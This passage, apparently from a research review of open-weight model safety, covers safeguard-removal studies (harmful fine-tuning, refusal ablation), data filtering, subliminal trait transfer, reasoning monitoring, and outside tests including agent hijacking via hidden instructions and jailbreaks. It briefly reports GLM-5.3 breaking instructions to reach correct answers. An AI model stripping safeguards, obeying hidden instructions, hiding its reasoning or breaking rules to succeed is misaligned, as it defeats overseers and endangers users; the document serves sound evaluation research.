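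In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) published software that removes a model's safeguards and tests the model before and after. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between the two versions. They work at FAR.AI, one of the organisations that later tested Inkling.

They estimate these capabilities by multiplying the share of dangerous requests that the model complies with by its accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of mostly harmless multiple-choice questions about related knowledge. For biology, they measured compliance using 283 questions written by one language model and graded the replies with another. A model that complies with 98% of requests and answers 74% of the multiple-choice questions correctly scores 0.98 × 0.74, or about 0.73.

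They removed safeguards either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by refusal ablation, which requires no training and edits the weights to suppress an internal signal associated with refusing. The table gives their biology scores, calculated from the published rates. "Score after" is the higher of the two methods' scores.

| Model | Complied as released | Complied after fine-tuning | Complied after ablation | Score before | Score after |
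|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 58% | 67% | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 70% | 85% | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 73% | 98% | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39% | 81% | 100% | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 78% | 99% | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 80% | No result | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 51% | No result | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75% | 79% | 92% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
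| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 98% | 99% | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20% | 95% | 100% | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21% | 92% | 98% | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. That broadly holds between the smallest and largest models, but the increase is not steady. Llama 3.1 8B has a wider gap than either 70B model because the 70B models complied with more requests to begin with. Llama 3.1 70B, which is missing from the paper's charts, has about the same gap after fine-tuning as the 1B model. The Qwen gap stops growing between 32B and 72B.

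A model's score after tampering is a better guide to danger than the gap between its scores before and after. The score after tampering rises more consistently with model size, and a model with no safeguards has no gap, however dangerous it is. The gap is useful for showing how misleading the released model's refusals would be as a guide to what an attacker could obtain. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest gap in the table. It complied with almost none of the biology requests as released, but with nearly all of them after ablation.

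Removing the safeguards barely changed most models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Dombrowski and colleagues take this as evidence that Meta's safety training mainly stops Llama from sharing dangerous knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place.

Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. The researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless answers, many of which were refusals of harmful requests. After training on 50 of these answers, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 74% of the dangerous biology requests, about the same as after training on harmful answers. After 1,000, it complied with 86%. A company that customises the model for an ordinary purpose therefore has to measure the refusal rate again.

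Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guessed at random and complied with every request would score 0.25. Correct answers to multiple-choice questions do not show that a model could guide someone through a real attack. The researchers call their measure a proxy and note that it may overstate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

### Why tampering evaluations are hard to compare

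Casper and colleagues believe that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, a tampering evaluation should report how much effort the attack took and how capable the resulting model was. Researchers have no standard way to measure either.

The choice of training data can greatly change the result. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B on harmful examples, it complied with 87% of dangerous cybersecurity requests, compared with 38% after fine-tuning on 50 harmless examples. A developer that tried only the second dataset could report that the model's safeguards had partly survived.

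Training budgets differ just as much. OpenAI imagined an attacker who could spend at least a million dollars, while the Safety Gap Toolkit runs on a single server with eight graphics processors. The smaller budget is enough to test how easily refusals disappear, but the larger one is better suited to studying how far an attacker could raise a model's capabilities. Neither result can replace the other. In cybersecurity, for example, gpt-oss never refused, yet extra training hardly improved its performance.

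Researchers have no agreed unit for the size of an attack, and may count training steps, pieces of text, computing power or human effort. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a safeguard that withstands one may be weaker than it sounds. Gathering the training data could be a greater obstacle, although they say it is unclear how much it would slow an attacker.

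How much an attack appears to damage a model also depends on the test used. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples left its accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions at 73%, but lowered the quality of its answers to simple trivia questions from 93% to 70%. Refusal ablation lowered the trivia score by only one point, so a developer that tested only fine-tuning would overestimate how much capability an attacker has to give up.

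Chance also affects how safe a fine-tuned model is. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds differed in measured safety. Sampling temperature and the content of the training data also affected measured safety. The size of these effects varied with the model and the length of training. Readers therefore cannot tell from a single reported fine-tuning run how typical it was.

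Safeguards that resist one kind of attack may fail against another, and nobody can test every combination of method, data and settings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst a model might do after realistic tampering. For now, a tampering result is most useful when the developer describes the attack well enough for readers to judge what kind of attacker it represents.

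### Which developers report such tests?

Casper and colleagues found tests of modified models only for gpt-oss. Dombrowski and colleagues had earlier found little about such tests in the documents of other large developers. Meta said it had assessed Llama for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not report its methods or results. Alibaba published a short safety test of Qwen2.5 that covered subjects such as fraud and privacy. As far as the researchers knew, neither company had tried to remove the safeguards before testing.

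A later and larger review also found few suitable tests. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and neglect the risks specific to open-weight ones. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches. Of the 37 model families they reviewed, released from 2025 to April 2026, only one met all four of the approaches labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none. That family may well be gpt-oss, given what Casper and colleagues found, but the two reviews did not necessarily apply the same standards.

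Since April 2026, Thinking Machines Lab has reported its fine-tuning study of Inkling, but Inkling's model card gives no scores that other researchers could compare with OpenAI's. Researchers could not easily produce such scores with the Safety Gap Toolkit, because on a server with eight H100 processors it can modify models of up to about 300 billion parameters, and Inkling has 975 billion.

Zhipu AI has gone further in principle. In their joint framework, it and Concordia AI say that developers should treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as "a necessary step for open-weight release". They recommend the most intensive testing for models that surpass the best closed ones and simpler evaluation for those well below the frontier, which would spare small developers the cost of a study like OpenAI's.

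The framework cites Zhipu AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of cautious release. Selected security partners tested the model first. The company then widened access, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework's account of the release does not specify whether those evaluations included adversarial fine-tuning.

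## What cannot be studied without the training data and code?

A tampering evaluation can show that a model has little knowledge of dangerous biology even after an attacker has stopped it from refusing, but not why. The developer may have removed the relevant text before training, or the model may be too small to have learned much from it. A researcher with the weights can measure what the model does and find internal features that accompany the behaviour. To explain how that behaviour arose, she usually has to know what data the developer used and what the training rewarded.

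Researchers often want to know whether a different training choice would have prevented a model's behaviour. Testing this requires training a second model that differs from the first only in that choice, which takes the original data, the original code and a lot of computing power. Some experiments on causes need only the weights. Researchers can suppress an internal signal and see whether refusals stop, or fine-tune two copies of a model on different data and compare them. But these experiments test only the finished model and the effects of later training, so they cannot show how the developer's own training choices contributed to the behaviour.

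### Filtering dangerous text

Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing text about it from the pretraining data, the text a model first learns from. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text filtered to remove biology related to weapons. The models were otherwise nearly alike, so the filter probably caused any large difference in their knowledge.

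The filter begins with a list of terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged, so they go straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, can then check the flagged documents and put back the harmless ones. For one model, the researchers discarded every flagged document without using the classifier, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a short final phase. For another, they used the classifier in the final phase only and removed 4.96% of the documents there. The classifier needed about 0.83% as much computation as the training.

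The filtered models knew much less about the subject than the unfiltered one and did about as well on other tests. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. The models regained the knowledge slowly, and the researchers put their resistance at more than ten times that of models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text.

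Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtered and unfiltered models both answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and such a passage.

OpenAI's gpt-oss looks like a counterexample. Casper and colleagues describe its data filtering as ineffective, citing OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini, in which the two models did about equally well in biology. The table lists what is known about the two cases.

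| | 6.9-billion-parameter models | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Method | List of terms, with a classifier in one version | Filter reused from GPT-4o, and several biology datasets cut by about half |
| Documents removed by the filter | 8.42% in the main phase, 4.96% or 9.36% in the final phase | Not stated |
| Computation for filtering | About 0.83% of training, for the classifier | Not stated |
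| Comparison | Nearly identical model trained on unfiltered text | o4-mini, a different model |
| Result | Much less knowledge, slow to return | Similar biology scores |

OpenAI's comparison supports a narrower conclusion than the word "ineffective" suggests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports one difference between the models' data, which is that o4-mini's did not have the same cut in biology datasets. The paper does not say whether OpenAI had also applied the GPT-4o filter to o4-mini's data. If it had, the comparison tested only the cut, not the filter. The models may also differ in size and in the rest of their training, either of which could hide an effect.

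Halving is also a much weaker measure than removal. A fact that appears in a hundred documents would still appear in about fifty, which may be enough for a model trained on trillions of tokens to learn it. If the two models could browse the web during the comparison, as gpt-oss could in OpenAI's main biology tests, they could have looked up what their training data left out.

The documents don't contain enough information to choose between these explanations, because OpenAI states neither how much data it filtered nor how much computation it spent on filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers similarly gave no precise details of what data they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked the result. A developer could supply these details in a paragraph, but an otherwise identical model without the filtering would require a separate training run, which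 would cost much more.

The lack of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data also limits what researchers can learn about models of biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) discusses Evo 2, whose developers left certain viral genomes out of its training data. Other researchers improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody knows how much protection the filter gave. The study avoids this problem by training protein models of several sizes from scratch with different amounts of filtering.

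The effect of filtering also depends on what is filtered. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, but fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, which need no special knowledge. If so, a statement such as OpenAI's, that it filtered "harmful content" with an emphasis on biosecurity, covers two kinds of filtering, one much more likely to work than the other.

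### Hidden teachers

Developers often train a model (the student) on text written by another model (the teacher). Chae and colleagues call the lack of standard disclosure about this the "hidden heritage problem". If a model refuses too much or too little, people who build on it can't tell whether its developer chose that behaviour or the model picked it up from a teacher. In the simplest case, a student trained on thousands of a teacher's conversations will probably copy its refusals, including their wording. Someone with the student's training data could find those refusals and remove them.

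In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from a teacher model's output even when the output has no apparent connection with the trait, which leaves nothing visible to remove. They called this subliminal learning. Their main experiments used GPT-4.1 through an OpenAI fine-tuning service that is no longer available, so nobody can repeat those exactly. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the part that used open-weight models.

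The researchers gave a teacher model a system prompt that told it to love a particular animal or person, then asked it only to continue sequences of numbers. After discarding malformed replies, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the sequences. They fine-tuned a control copy on numbers the model had written without that prompt. With Donald Trump as the target, the control version of Qwen2.5 7B named him in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student in about 78%. The original model declined to answer about 20% to 25% of the time. Students whose teachers had been told to love a politician declined less often, so training on numbers had also changed how readily the model refused a sensitive question.

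Inspecting the numbers would not have exposed the problem. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the panda-loving teacher's number sequences from the control's, and it did barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.53. A note naming the teacher and its system prompt would have helped a later investigator more than the data itself.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect in the same experiments. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect in Qwen2.5 7B depends on training a small adapter of a suitable size, and disappears when all the weights are trained instead. The effect also depends on the system prompt. One student model named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9%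 with an empty one. The untrained model did so in 8.9%. A researcher who did not know which prompt the developer had used in training could easily miss the trait.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree with Nief and colleagues about adapters. They produced the effect by training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a fully open model. Both results may be correct, since the model Nief and colleagues used is over forty times the size of Pythia-160M and has had chat training. If Nief and colleagues are right about large models, the effect matters much less to real releases, because developers usually train all the weights of a new model.

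### Does the teacher have to be a relative?

Cloud and colleagues found little transfer of traits through numbers unless the teacher and student had the same base model. If that rule held without exception, researchers could use a card that named the base model to identify which teachers might pass traits to a given student. Several later experiments support the rule. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of a love of cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

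*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports similar results for an ability. A copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B became better at counting letters after training on a more skilled copy's answers to unrelated requests, gaining 32.5 percentage points in the most successful version. A Nemotron model trained on a Qwen teacher's answers did not improve.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the rule. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Llama model on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Llama model then named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data did so in 57% to 80%. Each setting had only one run, though a smaller experiment with two runs per student showed the same gap. The paper also cites work in which traits passed between model families through ordinary prose,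 a much more common kind of training data than numbers.

Two ordinary open-weight models differ in so many ways that such experiments cannot show which shared property matters. Tang and colleagues could separate the properties because they used families of fully open models whose makers had changed only specific properties. In some families, the makers kept the random starting weights the same and shuffled the order of the training data, and in others they changed both. The researchers also used two models with the same data order but different starting weights.

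They counted a run as a success if the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did. The table gives their results for Pythia students trained on numbers. The last column covers only successful runs, so it overstates the typical effect.

| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median rise in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
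| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights clearly help transfer in Pythia, but they are not necessary for it. In the OLMo models, they mattered no more than shared training text. Some transfer also occurred between Pythia models of different sizes and between Pythia and OLMo, though it was usually small.

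These results suggest that a developer should worry most about a teacher that is an earlier version of the same model, because the two share their starting weights. This case is also easy to leave out of a model card, since a developer may not think of its own previous checkpoint as an outside influence. The evidence on unrelated teachers is weaker and mixed, but a student can still learn their refusals through plain imitation.

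Published training text may not reveal the teacher. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote its own training text, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each possible next token. The student still acquired the teacher's preference. Because the text contained nothing the teacher had written, an investigator would need the training code or a clear statement of the method to discover the teacher's role.

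Testing a teacher model is also not enough to predict what a student will inherit from it. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on documents that stated a preference for bears at the beginning, and others on documents that stated it at the end. Both kinds of teacher showed about the same preference for bears, but those trained on documents with the statement at the beginning passed on substantially less of it. A researcher would therefore also need to examine the teacher's training data.

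Datasets can carry influence in the same way. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that someone who filters or manipulates public data can shape other developers' models without their knowledge. A researcher could not trace this from a card that lists only "public web data".

### Test questions in the training data

Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a model tries many answers and a program or another model rewards the good ones. Suppose a team trains a Qwen model this way on mathematics problems, and the model's score on a public test rises from 50% to 75%. The same rise could occur because the model learned to reason better or, if Alibaba's pretraining data contained the test questions and their answers, mainly because the rewards made the model more likely to repeat what it had memorised.

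The researchers on evaluation awareness set Qwen2.5 aside, citing reports of contamination. Those reports also weaken general claims about reinforcement learning that rest on Qwen alone, because a method that seems to improve reasoning in Qwen might do little for a model that had not already been trained on the answers.

Researchers can use the weights to partly investigate whether a model has memorised test questions. They can give it the first half of a question and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. A perfect completion is strong evidence of memorisation, but a failure proves little, since a model may have memorised an answer without being able to reproduce the question. Researchers can also test the model on questions written after its release, or repeat the training with random rewards. If the score rises just as much with random rewards, correct feedback did not cause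 the improvement.

Researchers who have a model's training data can search it for the questions used to test the model. This search would show whether exact copies were present, but it would miss paraphrases and translations unless the researchers looked for those too. O'Brien and colleagues published the text on which they trained their models, so other people can run this search.

A short disclosure can also prevent misreadings. OpenAI says that the training data for its dangerous biology version of gpt-oss included questions from several public tests, such as GPQA and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A reader who knows this will not treat that version's high score on any of these tests as independent evidence of biological skill.

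Harmful requests in a model's training data can inflate its refusal rate in the same way. Researchers can write new requests to measure the difference in refusal rate, but they need the training records to identify the cause.

### Was the reasoning itself trained?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs of deception or harmful plans. How much researchers can learn from this reasoning depends on what the developer rewarded during training, because a model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide it.

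OpenAI says it put no "direct optimization pressure" on the reasoning of gpt-oss, in the hope that this would let others monitor the reasoning and study how reliable such monitoring is. It also cites a paper it signed with other laboratories. The paper asks developers to consider how their choices affect this kind of monitoring, but does not oblige them to publish those choices.

The word "direct" does not rule out indirect influences on the reasoning. OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss for solving problems, and a reward for the answer can change the reasoning that leads to it. OpenAI also used deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it responds. The card does not say whether this involved examples of reasoning for the model to imitate. If it did, a passage in which gpt-oss reasons about a safety rule may partly reflect those examples, even though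 nobody rewarded that passage.

A model might also copy a style of reasoning that was shaped by pressure on an earlier model. A company that trains a model on the written reasoning of gpt-oss, or of a model whose developer had penalised suspicious thoughts, could still truthfully say that it had put no pressure on its own model's reasoning. OpenAI's statement covers only the checkpoints it released, and anyone who fine-tunes gpt-oss can reward or punish its reasoning.

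Researchers with the weights can test whether reasoning affects an answer by changing a step and letting the model continue. This shows whether the model uses what it has written in that case, but not whether training taught it to leave something out. To compare gpt-oss's reasoning with another model's, they need a statement from the other developer that is as specific as the one for gpt-oss. The absence of such a statement from a model card is not evidence either way.

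### What fully open models have made possible

Pythia, released in 2023 by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is an early example of a fully open model family built for research. Newer families include OLMo and the Swiss model Apertus. They are useful for safety research partly because their saved checkpoints let researchers see when in training a behaviour appears. Tang and colleagues used such checkpoints to show that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one develop separately, which they could not have shown with a single finished model. Some checkpoints passed on preferences well but acquired them poorly, and others did the reverse.

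Fully open work also gives people who cannot afford to train a model material to study. O'Brien and colleagues built their models on the same architecture as a Pythia model and released filtered and unfiltered versions, as well as versions with other safeguards. Anyone can now look for internal differences between a model that never learned a subject and one that learned it and then had that knowledge suppressed.

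In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether actively working against unwanted knowledge during pretraining could be more effective than filtering. They alternated ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. A model with a billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. The experiment required control over pretraining from the beginning, so nobody could have done it with downloaded weights.

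Most of these models are small. gpt-oss-120b has more than 700 times as many parameters as Pythia-160M. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the models scored 50% on the standard biology test, and say that these models are weaker than others of similar size. They also did not train the models to follow instructions, so researchers cannot use them to study how filtering would affect a chatbot's refusals or an agent's use of tools.

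Large models are hard to retrain mostly because of the cost. Training a version of gpt-oss-120b on unfiltered data would take 2.1 million processor hours, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, not counting failed attempts. Even if OpenAI published all its data and code, very few safety researchers could repeat the full run. Most would search the data or train much smaller models on samples of it, which would still answer some of the questions about OpenAI's filter.

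Results from small models may not apply to large ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. The study removed individual words and fragments about medicine rather than whole documents, and the filtering had a greater effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on the filtered text needed about 7,000 times as much computation to reach the same performance in medicine as one trained on the unfiltered text. That trend may not continue in models a hundred times larger. Casper and colleagues point out that larger models may learn more from each document and so need more thorough filtering, and that a model might infer dangerous facts from harmless text.

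Findings from one model family may not hold in another, even when the models are small. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared equally often, which removed any pattern in their order. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

Full openness can also conflict with safety. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their dataset of filtered pretraining text as a precaution, apparently meaning the documents that the filter removed. They argue elsewhere in the paper that collecting good training data may be an attacker's main obstacle, and note that the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy cost over $200,000 to make. Releasing the removed documents could lower that obstacle. Withholding them offers only modest protection, however, because someone with the public training text and the published filtering code could probably recover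 much of the same material.

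## Do independent tests confirm developers' claims?

Outside tests of open-weight models seldom confirm or contradict a developer's safety claims, because most developers publish few claims that anyone could test. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them, and only nine had one at or before launch. Independent testers therefore mostly produce safety results where the developer has given none. They have had more capability scores to check, and have reproduced some of them.

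### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, tested the model soon afterwards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists its results alongside Zhipu AI's in four areas, but Zhipu AI had reported no results for three of them.

| Subject | Zhipu AI's claim | CAISI's finding | Outcome |
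|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | Scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 | Same results | Confirms |
| Coding, against open models | Strongest open model | Probably the strongest | Confirms |
| Coding, against closed models | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Below Opus 4.6 on an unpublished test | Contradicts, with reservations |
| Cyber capability | None | Similar to Opus 4.6 | Fills a silence |
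| Agent security | None | No successful hijacking by public attacks | Fills a silence |
| Safeguards | None | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests but no exploit-building tasks | Fills a silence |

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its cloud servers, using the settings that Zhipu AI recommends. It chose the FP8 version, which stores each weight in 8 bits, because Zhipu AI seems to serve that version to its users. It repeated the developer's tests on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, to check for errors in its set-up and for damage from quantization.

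That check covers the quality of the model's answers, but Kadadekar's experiments showed that a quantized copy can keep its quality and still refuse less. CAISI reports no comparison of refusals between the FP8 and 16-bit versions. Any difference may be small, since compliance rates hardly changed in Kaya's 8-bit copies, but those models were far smaller.

For its other mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Zhipu AI provides on GLM-5.2's Hugging Face page. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, so a tester who missed it might have accused Zhipu AI of exaggerating.

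The dispute over coding is harder to settle. PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test, requires a model to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Zhipu AI's claim was about standard benchmarks, which PortBench is not, but GLM-5.2 also trailed on SWE-bench Verified, which is one, with 75.3% against 87.1% for Opus 4.8. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets, which may not affect both models equally.

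### Hijacking and refusals

Agent hijacking means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent carries out an attacker's task. CAISI tested this in a simulated office with four attacker tasks and three hiding places: emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination of model, task and hiding place, it selected whichever of 31 publicly available attacks had worked best on a separate set of examples. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

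CAISI then used software that keeps writing new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs. It is still a better guide than the first to what a determined attacker could do, because a determined attacker would not stop at attacks already on the internet.

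To test refusals, CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, both as written and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. However, the model never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, in which an agent tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, even though each task could run to 300 turns. Its refusals therefore seem to depend heavily on whether the request sounds malicious.

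GLM-5.2 also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI tested each model as its users would typically run it, so the American models had their developers' external filters switched on and GLM-5.2, which people can download, had none. The comparison therefore reflects what users would encounter, but it cannot be used to determine how much of the gap comes from the models' training. CAISI also did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

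### Other tests of GLM-5.2

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

SaferAI's cyber result is compatible with CAISI's if SaferAI's tasks were more like ExploitBench than like openly malicious requests. The biology results are harder to compare because CAISI keeps its questions private, so outsiders cannot check whether they were more alarming than SaferAI's. Zhipu AI had published no refusal rate in either area for SaferAI to check.

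Testers agree more closely about the model's cyber capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and found it comparable to Opus 4.6, as CAISI had. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI overcame the refusals by trying again a few times.

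The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model's overall cyber capability is in a similar range to that of Opus 4.6, but less reliable. In a set of multi-stage attack challenges, GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages but solved none of the challenges. Three teams with different tests thus reached much the same estimate, which is good evidence about GLM-5.2 that doesn't depend on Zhipu AI's documents.

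### What a test through a hosted service shows

The Next Web does not say whether SaferAI tested downloaded weights or used Zhipu AI's own service, which may include filters and a hidden system prompt. CAISI tested open-weight models without using the developers' services or other hosts, and warns that tests through them may give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

Suppose a service receives 200 harmful requests. A filter blocks 180 before they reach the model, and the model declines 10 of the remaining 20. The tester sees 190 refusals, or 95%. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the model, which declined half of the requests that reached it, and nobody knows how it would have handled the other 180.

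A service's filters can block an answer but do not normally generate one, so if the service gives dangerous help, the weights behind it can probably produce that help too. If SaferAI did use Zhipu AI's service, its finding of no refusals would therefore be strong evidence that the weights comply with the same tasks. If the service had refused everything, SaferAI would have learned little about the weights, because the filters could have caused the refusals.

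Even this reasoning has limits, because the service may run a checkpoint that the developer has never published, and a hidden system prompt could make the model more or less compliant. Percentages also transfer less reliably than single examples, because a filter or prompt can change how often a behaviour occurs without eliminating it.

### GLM-5.3 and ExploitBench

Zhipu AI published cyber scores for its next model, GLM-5.3. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported on 14 August that the company claimed 54.4% on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5, a closed model from Anthropic. Nobody had independently verified these figures at the time.

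Anthropic later ran the same benchmark on GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model produced complete working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. The two companies probably counted different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict Zhipu AI's much higher figure of 54.4%.

ExploitBench has 41 software flaws and 16 "flags", which mark progress from triggering a crash to taking full control. A model can earn many flags without completing an attack. For example, CAISI reports that Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, captured 57.2% of the available flags, while Anthropic counted complete exploits in only 56 of 410 attempts, or 14%. If Zhipu AI counted flags, its score puts GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview, and so does Anthropic's count.

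Anthropic's result therefore gives Zhipu AI's claim some support. That support is stronger because Anthropic is a competitor with no obvious reason to flatter GLM-5.3, although it does have a commercial interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous. The result is not a reproduction, because Anthropic used a different measure and may have tested different weights. The weights may differ because Zhipu AI announced its score about two weeks before the planned public release and said it would strengthen the model's safeguards in the meantime.

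Zhipu AI also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Irregular then tested the model and found that it refused none of the offensive tasks and completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*.

This result nearly contradicts Zhipu AI's safety claim, but the company has a reasonable defence. It said its safeguards were meant to permit authorised security testing, and a simulated attack may look like an authorised test. If Irregular ran the weights alone, the screening and monitoring systems would also have been absent. CAISI's openly malicious requests would be a fairer test of whether the training worked.

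Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after being told not to, and so reached correct answers by breaking the rules. A capability test that records only success would miss this.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and August

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI tested the model in April 2026 and placed it nearer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. But CAISI did reproduce DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond.

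Both can be right because the companies and CAISI compared models on different tests. V4 Pro scored close to Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond (90% against 91%), but well below it on PortBench (44% against 60%) and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles (46% against 63%). DeepSeek's report included neither of the last two. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, which guards against picking those on which V4 Pro did badly. DeepSeek's score was reproducible, but the other tests did not support the company's broader claim.

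CAISI combines the tests with a model from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for comparing exam candidates:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

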